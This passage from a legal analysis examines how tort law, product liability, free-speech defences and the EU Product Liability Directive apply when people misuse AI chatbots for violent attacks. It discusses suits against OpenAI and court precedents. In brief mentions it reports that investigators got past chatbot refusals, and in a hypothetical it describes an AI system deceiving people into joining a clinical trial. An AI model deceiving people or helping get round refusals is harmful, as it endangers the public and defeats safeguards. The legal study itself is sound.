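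OpenAI's "imminent" requirement also fits the formula poorly, because an attack eight months away does as much damage as one tomorrow and gives the police longer to prevent it. British Columbia adds in its complaint that the company's privacy policy already allowed it to share personal data with authorities to protect the public. But a company that reports too readily may drive troubled people away from a service that could have steered them towards help, and that harm also counts towards B.

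### Cause in fact

The plaintiff must next show that the injury would probably not have happened without the breach. A family suing over what a chatbot said usually has trouble showing this because the attacker could have learned the same thing elsewhere. OpenAI says that ChatGPT gave Ikner, the Florida gunman, facts available across the internet. As a student, he could have seen for himself when the student union was busy. EIN Presswire's *Lawsuit* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, he got his guns from his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy. The family has a stronger argument on this element if the transcripts show that ChatGPT encouraged him.

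If an attacker without training carried out a biological attack, the victims could more easily show that the attacker needed the AI model, because an untrained person is less likely to have been able to do it alone. If the developer has tested how much its model helps novices, those tests may be the best evidence.

A family suing OpenAI for not alerting the police faces the question of what the police would have done with eight months' warning. OpenAI says that Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT fell from an average of about 30 messages a day to about three from November 2025. That might mean she relied on it less as the attack approached, but it doesn't show whether a police visit in the summer would have changed her course. The fertiliser case is discouraging for plaintiffs on this point. The Port Authority had also argued that the makers should have told dealers to check their buyers, but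 the court refused to presume that a warning would have stopped such determined men.

Breach and causation also depend on different probabilities, so some careless developers escape liability. Suppose that the $50 million safeguard would have cut the yearly chance of the attack from 5 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000. Leaving it out is a breach, because the reduction is 1 in 1,000. But the safeguard would have stopped only one attack in five, so if the attack comes, the families can't show that the safeguard would probably have prevented it. They would lose even if it had cost only a dollar. Negligence law therefore gives a developer little reason to buy any one of several such safeguards, although together they might stop most attacks. A plaintiff would do better to argue that the company should have had all of them.

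### Proximate cause and the attacker's own crime

Even a breach that made the difference may be too remote for the law to assign responsibility, and an intervening criminal act is the classic reason. The test came up after the 1995 bombing of the Murrah federal building in Oklahoma City. The lawyer Johnnie Cochran sued ICI Explosives, whose fertiliser may have gone into the bomb, on behalf of 250 victims and survivors, as Los Angeles Times' *Oklahoma* reported. Russell (1996), in *Gaines-Tabb v. Ici Explosives USA, Inc*, set out the rule in Oklahoma. A later act ends the first party's responsibility if it was

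- independent of the first party's conduct,
- enough by itself to bring about the injury, and
- not reasonably foreseeable.

On the last point, the victims alleged that ICI employees attended a trade symposium in the early 1970s at which a speaker imagined somebody driving a 20-ton lorry load of ammonium nitrate into a town. Judge Russell accepted that ICI might have foreseen an attempt to bomb something, somewhere in the United States, but held that this did not make the bombing legally foreseeable, because the typical buyer was a farmer. He also held that the fertiliser's availability may have made the crime easier but did not invite it. An appeals court agreed in 1998. Roth followed it a year later, endorsing the view that scattered attacks over 30 years had made another one only "a remote or theoretical possibility".

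Judge William Hoeveler joined the decision in the World Trade Center case, but he wrote that it rested on the lack of foreseeability, "a slender and temporal reed", and that experience might in time create new duties for manufacturers. He was right about the New Jersey part of the opinion, which depends on what the industry could have anticipated. But under the New York part, a maker has no such duty even if the misuse is foreseeable, so more attacks would not have helped the Port Authority there.

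After the September 11 attacks, victims on the ground and their families sued American and United Airlines, Boeing and the Port Authority, which was now a defendant. The defendants argued that they had no duty to guard against hijackers deliberately crashing planes into buildings. Judge Alvin Hellerstein of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York refused to dismiss the claims in *In Re September 11 Litigation* (2003). He wrote that even if no terrorist had done this before, airlines could foresee that a hijacked plane might crash and kill people on the ground, according to Firehouse's *Judge Allows 9/11 Suits Against Airlines*.

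The most important difference from the fertiliser cases is control. The judge found that the aviation defendants "controlled who came into the planes and what was carried ..." (Los Angeles Times, 2003), whereas the fertiliser makers had no control over a sack once they had sold it. Purpose also matters, because airlines screen passengers to prevent violence on planes, while fertiliser has no such protective purpose. The claim against Boeing shows that control at the moment of the attack isn't always necessary. Boeing wasn't flying the planes, but Shannon wrote in FlightGlobal that the claim rested on its design of cockpit doors, which exist partly to keep intruders out.

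The judges also described the crime at different levels of detail. Russell asked whether ICI could have foreseen this bombing, while Hellerstein asked whether the airlines could have foreseen a crash after a hijacking. Almost any attack is unforeseeable if it is described in enough detail. Hellerstein later took a narrower view of the airlines' duty. In 2009 he ruled that American had no duty to the victims of a United flight that it had not screened. In 2012 he found that United owed nothing to the leaseholder of 7 World Trade Center, which collapsed after hijackers on an American flight struck another tower. He reasoned that this sequence was outside United's "range of apprehension" (Insurance Journal, 2012).

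A chatbot running on its developer's servers looks more like the airline than the fertiliser. The developer sees each request and can refuse it or close the account, and its safeguards against violence are meant to prevent such crimes. Published weights look like the fertiliser, because the developer cannot control them after release. Developers who publish weights would therefore face less liability than those who keep control, even though published models are easier to misuse. Plaintiffs would be left with the argument available under SB 1047, that releasing the weights was itself careless.

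Foreseeability should be easier to prove against AI developers than against fertiliser makers, given the companies' own safety plans and the results of GAO's tests. But no AI-assisted attack has yet killed thousands, and judges who look for precedents, as the fertiliser judges did, could find the first one unforeseeable. Hellerstein's framing of the question avoids this problem. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) discusses a similar proposal, that courts should ask whether a class of failure was foreseeable. Yao accepts that this test helps to establish a duty, but objects that it does not show how to divide fault between developer and user.

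The RAND study found that developers face real exposure to claims over third parties' misuse, but also considerable uncertainty about how courts will treat those claims, and it expected that states might differ sharply. The precedents reflect this uncertainty, since none of the cases went through a trial on whether a company had been negligent. Judges dismissed the bombing suits, and the September 11 claims that survived ended in settlements. *The September 11, 2001 Terrorist Attack and Litigation Aftermath* reports that claims totaled more than $30 billion and that the litigation ended in December 2017, more than 16 years after the attacks.

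Some plaintiffs try to avoid this problem by suing a company for helping the attacker. The Restatement, as Yao describes it, makes a person liable for giving substantial assistance or encouragement to someone else's wrong, so the attacker's crime is part of the claim instead of an obstacle to it. British Columbia accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting. But these claims usually require knowledge. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim under an anti-terrorism statute by the family of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub, holding that social media companies were not accomplices to that attack just because they knew in general that a terrorist group used their services. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a better case on knowledge than most, since they say OpenAI staff read the chats, but the company would answer that it shut the account and knew nothing of a plan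 to attack the school.

Under a California law, AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability just by arguing that the system acted autonomously. That helps the victims of a cyberattack carried out by an AI agent, but the law doesn't prevent a developer from blaming the person who ordered the attack.

### Damages

In wrongful death and injury cases, loss is the easiest element for the plaintiff to prove. British Columbia's claim is less certain. The province wants OpenAI to pay punitive damages and the cost of the emergency response, a replacement school and a wellness centre. American courts often refuse to let governments recover the ordinary cost of emergency services, reasoning that taxpayers have already agreed to pay it.

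For a larger attack, a general rule against recovering purely financial losses would reduce a developer's liability much more. In 2001 New York's highest court rejected claims from businesses that had lost trade when a building collapse closed the streets around them, because the collapse had not damaged their property. An attack on a power grid might cost shops and factories billions in lost sales, most of which they could not recover from anyone. Even developers that can pay everything they owe would therefore be liable for less than the full harm.

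The attacker's share of the blame further reduces what the developer owes, as it would under the AI LEAD Act. In California, a defendant can owe all of a victim's economic losses, such as lost income, but it owes damages for grief and suffering only in proportion to its own share of the blame.

### Where the suits stand

In September OpenAI asked Judge Corley to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. Its motions said that the shooting involves the province's policing, mental health treatment and gun laws, and that the witnesses and records are there (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). On 18 November the company added arguments on the substance, saying that it had no duty to warn the police, that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, and that ChatGPT isn't a product.

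OpenAI also tried to keep the chats secret, and largely failed. On 3 December Corley rejected its arguments based on the Canadian police investigation, a US law on stored communications and British Columbian privacy law. No Canadian authority had formally asked her to seal anything, and British Columbia, a plaintiff, opposed sealing. According to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), the complaints must go on the public record on 8 December with little removed beyond instructions for making weapons. The parties still have to agree on redactions to the full logs, which exceed 4,000 pages.

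The order does not address who was at fault, though Corley called ChatGPT's responses to a user who identified herself as a struggling minor a "central issue". With public logs, lawyers, legislators and other developers outside the case will be able to judge for themselves whether the June 2025 chats looked like a credible threat. So far they have had to rely on one side's account or the other's.

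Corley has set a hearing for 17 December on whether the cases should move to British Columbia. *Tarasoff* would not bind a court there, and Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering at roughly half a million Canadian dollars. The move could therefore reduce the damages OpenAI expects to pay without any court finding that it was careful.

The Florida suits are at a similar stage. In its first motion, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it asked the court to dismiss three suits, arguing that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and on 25 November Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported that the company had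 moved to dismiss the new versions as well. Florida's attorney general is conducting a separate criminal inquiry. If the judge lets the civil suits proceed, the families will be able to demand documents and question OpenAI's employees under oath, but they will still have to prove negligence at trial unless the company settles.

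## Product liability, strict liability and the free-speech defence

Many of the suits against OpenAI add claims for strict product liability, which makes the maker of a defective product liable for injuries the defect causes, however careful the maker was. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) follows a common pattern, pairing strict liability counts for defective design and failure to warn with a negligence version of each. Victims of an attack can use these claims even if they were never customers. Florida, for example, extends strict product liability to foreseeable bystanders, and almost everyone killed by a pathogen would be a bystander.

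### Whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability developed around physical things, and courts have generally refused to extend it to ideas or words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), an appeals court declined to hold an encyclopedia's publisher strictly liable to two mushroom pickers who relied on the book and needed liver transplants. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had counted as products because pilots use them as instruments. A chatbot's explanation of how viruses spread is like the encyclopedia, while attack code it writes that works as soon as the user runs it is more like the chart.

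Victims of violence have met the same obstacle. After a 14-year-old shot and killed three schoolmates in Kentucky in 1997, their parents sued the makers of games, films and websites that he had used. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court held that the ideas in them were not products.

The leading decision on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app, and his mother sued the app's maker and Google. Judge Anne Conway let most of the mother's claims go ahead and held that the app was a product as far as the claims arose from defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of an age check or any way to report a problem,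 and characters that stuttered like people.

Judges in the social media addiction cases make the same distinction. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's award of millions of dollars against Meta and YouTube for harm to a minor. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had hurt the plaintiff regardless of the content that appeared there. Meta expects to win on appeal.

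The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, called the line between an app's defects and its ideas illusory, because nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app does. His point is stronger for misuse than for addiction. An endless feed may keep a teenager awake whatever it shows, but a missing weapons filter matters only because of the answers it would have blocked. Plaintiffs in misuse cases therefore have to attribute the harm to a missing feature. The family of Tiru Chabba, whom the Florida State University gunman killed, alleges that OpenAI failed to create a product that would refrain from discussions like the gunman's, News From The States reported. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* adds that the family wanted guardrails that would alert someone when police might need to investigate.

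*Garcia* is a weak precedent. It decided only whether the claims could proceed, Conway refused to allow an early appeal, and the parties settled before anyone tested the evidence. Lawyers also disagree about how much it decided. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) says it confirms that courts are extending product liability to AI systems, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written by defence lawyers, says the product question remained open. Conway's words support Chambers' reading, but no other court has to follow them.

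OpenAI's lawyers have called ChatGPT a "software based service", as National Law Review noted, and in October 2026 they told the Florida court that it can't be considered a product at all, according to Field. Google argued in May that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" don't suit product liability, as Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reported. Unlike a drill, which stays the same after its buyer takes it home, a chatbot stays on the company's computers, changes with updates and writes a new answer each time.

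ChatGPT differs from a physical product such as a drill, but the difference doesn't obviously favour AI companies. A drill maker loses control of the drill when it is sold, whereas OpenAI can repair ChatGPT for every user at once, so OpenAI is better placed to prevent the next injury. OpenAI's other filings may also weaken its argument that ChatGPT is not a product. In a dispute over legal advice, it told a federal court that ChatGPT is "a tool", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026), and tools are ordinary products. If OpenAI wins the argument anyway, victims lose strict product liability but keep their negligence claims.

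Conway's ruling on Google could affect any developer whose model runs inside another company's app. She let the mother sue Google as the maker of a component part, because Google had allegedly contributed the underlying technology and played a substantial role in building it into the app. Goldman feared that developers would respond by refusing to let others build on their models. That would harm many legitimate businesses, though it would also remove intermediaries like the one that passed refused biology prompts to other models.

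### Design defects and the safer alternative

A product has a design defect if the plan for it is unsafe, so that every copy has the flaw. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and whether leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. The rules differ in California and Florida, where families are suing OpenAI over mass shootings. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff in California can show either that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect or that its design caused the injury. In the second case, the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's Supreme Court declined in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) to require proof of an alternative design, although a lawyer who has one will still present it to the jury.

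California's rule could make a large difference to a catastrophic misuse case. In an ordinary negligence suit, a victim's family loses if nobody can estimate how much a safeguard would have reduced the risk. Under *Barker*, once the family has linked the design to the attack, that uncertainty counts against the developer.

Four alternatives are likely to come up in a misuse case:

- Better refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Every large developer already does some of this, so the dispute would be over whether a stronger version existed. GAO's investigators got past the refusals of all four chatbots they tried. A plaintiff would cite this as proof of a defect, and a developer would reply that nobody in the industry had anything better.
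- Output filters, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A user who talks the model into helping still has to get past the filter. Anthropic's restrictions on biology queries show that a developer can do this, but they also block honest researchers.
- Identity checks before a customer gets expert help with pathogens or hacking. These cost users their privacy, and a determined group can use a front company.
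- Account bans that hold. The Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second account after OpenAI closed her first.

The claim about bans is probably the easiest to win, because the developer has already decided the user is dangerous. In another suit, a woman alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated her ex-boyfriend's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that an employee restored it the next day. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), police later arrested him on charges that included bomb threats. The claim still has limits, because a human reviewer decided the ban was a mistake, and a company that never reversed bans would shut out many innocent people.

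A plaintiff also has to show that the alternative would have prevented the injury. Product liability may help here, since the jury judges the design as a whole and so can consider all four safeguards together.

Most of these alternatives are no longer available once a developer publishes the weights, so the plaintiff would have to argue that the developer should have removed dangerous knowledge before release or not published at all. Courts are generally reluctant to accept the second argument, because an alternative design normally means a safer version of the product rather than no product.

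Plaintiffs could also claim a manufacturing defect, which is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in a bottle. If a developer's published rules state that its model never helps with weapons, and the model does, that answer is arguably a manufacturing defect, and the developer would be liable however careful it had been. A court might well reply that a tendency present in every copy of the model is part of the design. But the argument has some force for a rare failure that the developer tried to prevent.

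### When the user's misuse defeats the claim

A manufacturer is responsible for the uses and misuses of its product that it could reasonably foresee. If someone stands on a chair to change a bulb and the chair collapses, the manufacturer can't defend itself by saying that chairs are for sitting. A company that sells transcription software would have a good defence if terrorists used it to type up their meetings, since it had no reason to plan for that. A general chatbot's developer can hardly use this defence against a claim over weapons advice, because it tests for such advice before release.

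OpenAI has already raised misuse as a defence in a suit over the suicide of Adam Raine, who was 16. Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports the company's argument that Raine misused ChatGPT, broke its terms of service and ignored its requests that he seek help. In a suit over an attack, the terms of service would also help the plaintiff, because a company that forbids weapons planning has foreseen it. Users' promises to the company also don't bind the strangers they kill.

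A manufacturer can still win when the crime was foreseeable. In 1986 a New York woman died after taking Tylenol capsules laced with cyanide. Johnson & Johnson could foresee this, because a poisoner had killed seven people in the Chicago area the same way in 1982. But it had since given the package three tamper-resistant features, when federal rules required only one, and in *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988) a judge rejected the family's claim. No package can stop every determined poisoner. An AI developer with several working layers of protection would make the same argument, and it should succeed more often than the argument that the attack was unforeseeable.

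Weapons makers have won for a different reason. Victims of a 1993 shooting on a New York commuter train sued the maker of the gunman's hollow-point bullets, which expand on impact. In *McCarthy v. Olin* (1997), an appeals court held that the bullets were not defective, because expanding was their purpose. The developer of a general chatbot can't use this defence, because planning a massacre is not the chatbot's purpose.

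### Failure to warn

A product can also be defective because its maker left out a warning. According to Mondaq's article on the social media cases, these claims will probably matter more against AI companies than they did against social media, and plaintiffs will cite dangerous instructions as one of the risks. Failure-to-warn claims suit accidents and dependency better than deliberate attacks. Conway accepted the claim in *Garcia* because the mother alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had been warned. An attacker already knows that his plan is dangerous, and under Florida law a user's knowledge of the risk breaks the causal link.

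A warning is useful only if it reaches somebody who can intervene. A developer that knew of a way to defeat its model's safeguards, and licensed the model to a laboratory supplier without saying so, might be liable for failing to warn if a warning would have led the supplier to add its own checks. Whether the developer must warn the police about a particular user is a separate question, which depends on the duty to protect strangers.

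### Abnormally dangerous activities

Some activities make whoever carries them out liable for the harm even if nothing was defective and nobody was careless. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. The older Restatement lists six factors for judges to weigh:

1. whether there is a high degree of risk;
2. whether the harm is likely to be great;
3. whether reasonable care can't eliminate the risk;
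4. whether the activity is not a matter of common usage;
5. whether it is inappropriate to the place;
6. whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The newer Restatement reduces these to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be one of common usage.

Gabriel Weil, the critic of Illinois's SB 3444, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous activities. His argument is strongest on how much harm these systems could cause and, given the GAO tests, on the limits of what reasonable care can prevent. The probability of a catastrophic attack is much harder to establish because nobody has yet carried one out with a model's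 help, and judges may want evidence of a high risk before they stop requiring plaintiffs to prove fault.

Strict liability affects whether a developer carries on an activity at all, a decision that negligence law mostly ignores. Suppose a model earns its developer $30 million a year but, even with every reasonable safeguard, adds a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of an attack that does $130 billion of damage. The expected damage is $130 million a year. Under negligence, the developer has taken reasonable care, so it owes nothing and releases the model. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $130 million a year and would hold the model back, provided it could really be made to pay.

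Whether the developer should hold back depends on what everyone else gains from the model. If the model is worth another $50 million a year to its users, its total benefits come to $80 million and the public is better off without it. If it helps researchers find drugs worth $200 million a year, the total comes to $230 million, and strict liability has kept a valuable model off the market. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Richard Posner refused to impose strict liability on a chemical maker whose product leaked from a railway car in a Chicago suburb. He reasoned that ordinary care could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough. A developer would argue that ordinary care can also prevent misuse of its model, but the GAO tests are evidence against this.

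The common usage objection is probably the most serious. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and courts have long excluded driving from strict liability because nearly everyone does it. The reply is that the relevant activity is building and releasing frontier models, which only a few companies do. Drivers also impose similar risks on one another, while AI developers impose risk on people who have never trained a model. However, the commentary to the newer Restatement treats electricity transmission as common usage, although only a few companies do it, because the wires are everywhere. A court that followed this comparison would probably find that offering an everyday chatbot is common usage. The objection is weaker for a model built specifically for designing viruses. The older Restatement treats common usage as only one of six factors, so a plaintiff has a better chance in states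 that still use it.

Misuse raises a further problem because the developer's activity does no harm until a criminal exploits it. In *Martin v. Harrington & Richardson* (1984), an appeals court declined to treat selling handguns as an ultrahazardous activity, an older term for the same idea, because the danger lay in how people used them. By contrast, in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), Alaska's highest court held the companies responsible for a store of explosives strictly liable after thieves blew it up. The thieves had broken into the store, near Anchorage, in 1973 and set off the explosion to hide the theft, damaging buildings up to two miles away. The court reasoned that it was hardly extraordinary for thieves to destroy the evidence. A developer that lets hackers steal a dangerous model's weights resembles the explosives companies, while one whose customer commits a crime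 with its model resembles the gun maker.

### The First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to punish speech. It also limits private lawsuits, because a court that awards damages is using state power. AI companies argue that damages for a chatbot's words would therefore be unconstitutional. In *Garcia*, Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She asked whether a human being had made an expressive choice, a question she took from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media.

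Goldman replied that strings of words are speech by definition, and that the judge should have asked who was speaking. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argued that the ruling "misses the mark", and FIRE, a free-speech group, stressed in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) how much people now rely on AI to communicate and find information. The opposing view is that a model predicts the next word from statistics and has nothing to express. Goldman's side has the better argument, since readers benefit from information whoever or whatever composed it, and a government free to censor chatbots could control much of what people learn. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow in the Florida shooting cases has told the court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct.

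Even if a chatbot's output is speech, the First Amendment doesn't protect all speech that helps criminals. In 1993 James Perry murdered a Maryland woman, her son and the boy's nurse on behalf of the woman's former husband. Perry had followed *Hit Man*, a murder manual published by Paladin Press. To get an early ruling on the constitutional question, Paladin conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book and had known that they would. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the victims' families from suing Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. Supreme Court precedent protects abstract advocacy of crime, but the appeals court did not extend that protection to the book's step-by-step instructions. Paladin settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book.

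Victims of AI misuse can cite *Rice* to show that instructions may lead to liability, but developers can cite it too, because the court suggested that the First Amendment might bar claims based only on foreseeing that someone could misuse information. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court likewise required proof of at least recklessness before a state could convict a man for threatening messages. A developer that trains its model to refuse to help with murder doesn't intend to help murderers. *Rice* is a much stronger precedent against someone who removes a model's safeguards and advertises it to criminals.

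A plaintiff can reply that a book is the same for every reader and its publisher never meets the killer, whereas a chatbot answers one person, who may have just described his plan. The plaintiff can also argue that a claim about account bans or identity checks concerns the company's conduct, not the ideas in its answers. Goldman would count these design choices as expression too. He went further on identity checks, arguing that an app can't be defective for lacking an age check because the First Amendment prohibits the government from requiring one online. A month after he wrote, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), so his argument no longer holds in that absolute form.

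Claims over plain factual text remain vulnerable to the First Amendment defence, and a court that wants to avoid ruling on that defence will probably insist on a design claim. A design claim suits a family whose case is about a failed ban, but it helps much less if the family can point only to a few accurate answers about a building's opening hours.

### Section 230

Section 230, which protects websites from liability for their users' posts, covers only information that somebody else provided. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information counts as a provider, so a company that helps to write something loses the protection for it. AI models compose their own answers, and Mondaq's article on the social media cases concludes that AI companies will find the defence harder to sustain. It notes that in 2023 Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a hearing that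 generative AI might fall outside the law, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to distance the industry from Section 230 in the Senate.

A developer could argue that the model only recombines other people's writing from its training data, or that the user supplied the substance in his prompt. The first argument is weak where the text is new, since human authors also learn from what they read. It is stronger when a chatbot searches the web and copies out a bomb recipe, and the second is stronger when the chatbot merely translates instructions the user pasted in. A search engine that listed the same recipe would have a good defence, which gives developers some reason to have their chatbots quote sources instead of explaining.

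The two speech defences also conflict. A developer that claims the answers as its own expression in order to use the First Amendment undermines the claim that somebody else provided them. Character Technologies avoided saying who the speaker was by relying on users' right to receive speech. Goldman thought that this gave up some of the strongest First Amendment arguments.

### The European Union's directive

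The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, defines software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write its rules into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. But an older product that is substantially modified counts as a new one, so a developer that keeps upgrading an old model may bring it under the new rules.

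A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets.
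- If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows that they are likely.

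The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can remove this defence in some circumstances. A developer whose own testers had found the weakness could not use this defence.

The directive also doesn't reduce a company's liability when a third party's act helped cause the damage. The preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a security flaw. If a user in Lyon made a pathogen with the help of a defective model, his victims could recover in full from the developer, which could then pursue him for his share. An American jury might instead assign most of the blame to the user and leave the families to collect that share of the damages from him.

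All this depends on whether a model that helps a murderer is defective. The preamble extends foreseeable use to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as misuse by inattentive machine operators and children. A terrorist's request is not that kind of misuse, so a developer would argue that the law does not cover it. The victims would reply that the public is entitled to expect a chatbot to refuse such a request, just as it expects a bank's software to resist thieves. The preamble also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product, so the American dispute over design and content may well recur in European courts. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is also exempt, which would probably cover a hobbyist who posts a modified model.

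European victims who want to sue for negligence instead must do so under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have given them access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that a developer's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

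Only individuals can claim under the new Product Liability Directive, and only for death, injury, lost data and damage to property that they don't use solely for work. After an attack on a power grid, the family of a patient who died when a hospital lost power could sue, but a factory could not recover its lost sales. The old directive let member states cap a maker's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical defective items, at no less than €70 million. The new directive removes that option.

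## When the damage exceeds what a company can pay

Even where the law sets no cap on liability, a company's own wealth limits what victims can collect. Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay a judgment in full "judgment-proof". Being judgment-proof also weakens a defendant's incentive to be careful, as Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 treats the risk of a $100,000 liability like the same risk of a $30,000 one, because he loses everything either way.

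### A million deaths and a trillion-dollar company

Suppose a user makes a pathogen with a model's help, and the pathogen kills a million people. At $13 million per death, the loss is $13 trillion. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so suppose the developer is worth that much. Suppose also that the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and that a court would certainly hold the developer liable.

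- The expected harm is $13 trillion ÷ 10,000, or $1.3 billion a year.
- The developer can lose at most $1.4 trillion, so its expected liability is $140 million a year, about 11 percent of the harm.

Victims would collect less than $1.4 trillion, because much of that value depends on future profits that would disappear after such an attack. But the figure is a fair measure of what the owners stand to lose, which is what matters for their incentives.

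The developer's liability stops growing at about 108,000 deaths. Past that point, as Weil argued in Noema, a company has no financial reason to prevent further harm. An early-warning system that held the death toll to 200,000 instead of a million would save 800,000 lives but would not reduce what the company pays. For a developer worth $5 billion, liability stops growing at 385 deaths.

In Shavell's model, an injurer spends x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). The loss is L and the injurer's assets are y. Society wants him to choose the x that minimises

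x + p(x) × L

but if y is smaller than L, an injurer who is strictly liable and indifferent to risk minimises

x + p(x) × y

so he stops spending too soon. If his assets are low enough, he spends nothing.

The problem is milder under negligence, because a careful defendant owes nothing. Suppose a safeguard costs the developer $100 million a year and would stop six attacks in ten, preventing $780 million of expected harm a year. Under strict liability, it cuts the developer's expected liability from $140 million to $56 million, a saving of only $84 million, so the developer leaves it out. Under negligence, installing it removes the full $140 million of expected liability, so the developer installs it. This advantage depends on courts recognising the safeguard as part of reasonable care. If the developer expected to lose only half of such cases, its expected liability without the safeguard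 would be $70 million, and it would leave the safeguard out.

### Making the company pay in smaller cases

Gabriel Weil, who wants courts to hold AI developers strictly liable, has proposed using punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish and deter. Since nobody can collect in full after the largest catastrophes, Weil would "pull forward" the liability. When a company's conduct causes a smaller harm that it can afford to pay for, the court would also charge it for the risk that the same conduct could have caused a catastrophe.

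Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a clinical trial and tricks people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion in harm, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages.

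In the pathogen example, the developer can't pay $11.6 trillion of the $13 trillion, which leaves an expected $1.16 billion a year uncollected. Suppose the same weak safeguards also create a 1 in 100 chance each year that somebody makes a cruder pathogen, which kills 20 people and dies out. Compensation for those deaths is $260 million, which the developer can pay. To make the developer expect to pay the missing $1.16 billion a year, the court has to add $116 billion to that compensation, because one hundredth of $116 billion is $1.16 billion. The $100 million safeguard then saves the developer about $780 million a year, the same as it saves everyone else.

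Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for a plaintiff's share of the punitive award, S:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could collect for, CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm that the conduct could have been expected to cause. In the example, CT is $2.6 million, one hundredth of $260 million, so the 20 families together get 100 times $1.16 billion, or $116 billion.

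The last fraction measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophe. EP is an elasticity that equals 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10 percent. EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms. The fraction keeps companies from gaining much by preventing small, embarrassing incidents without reducing the large risk.

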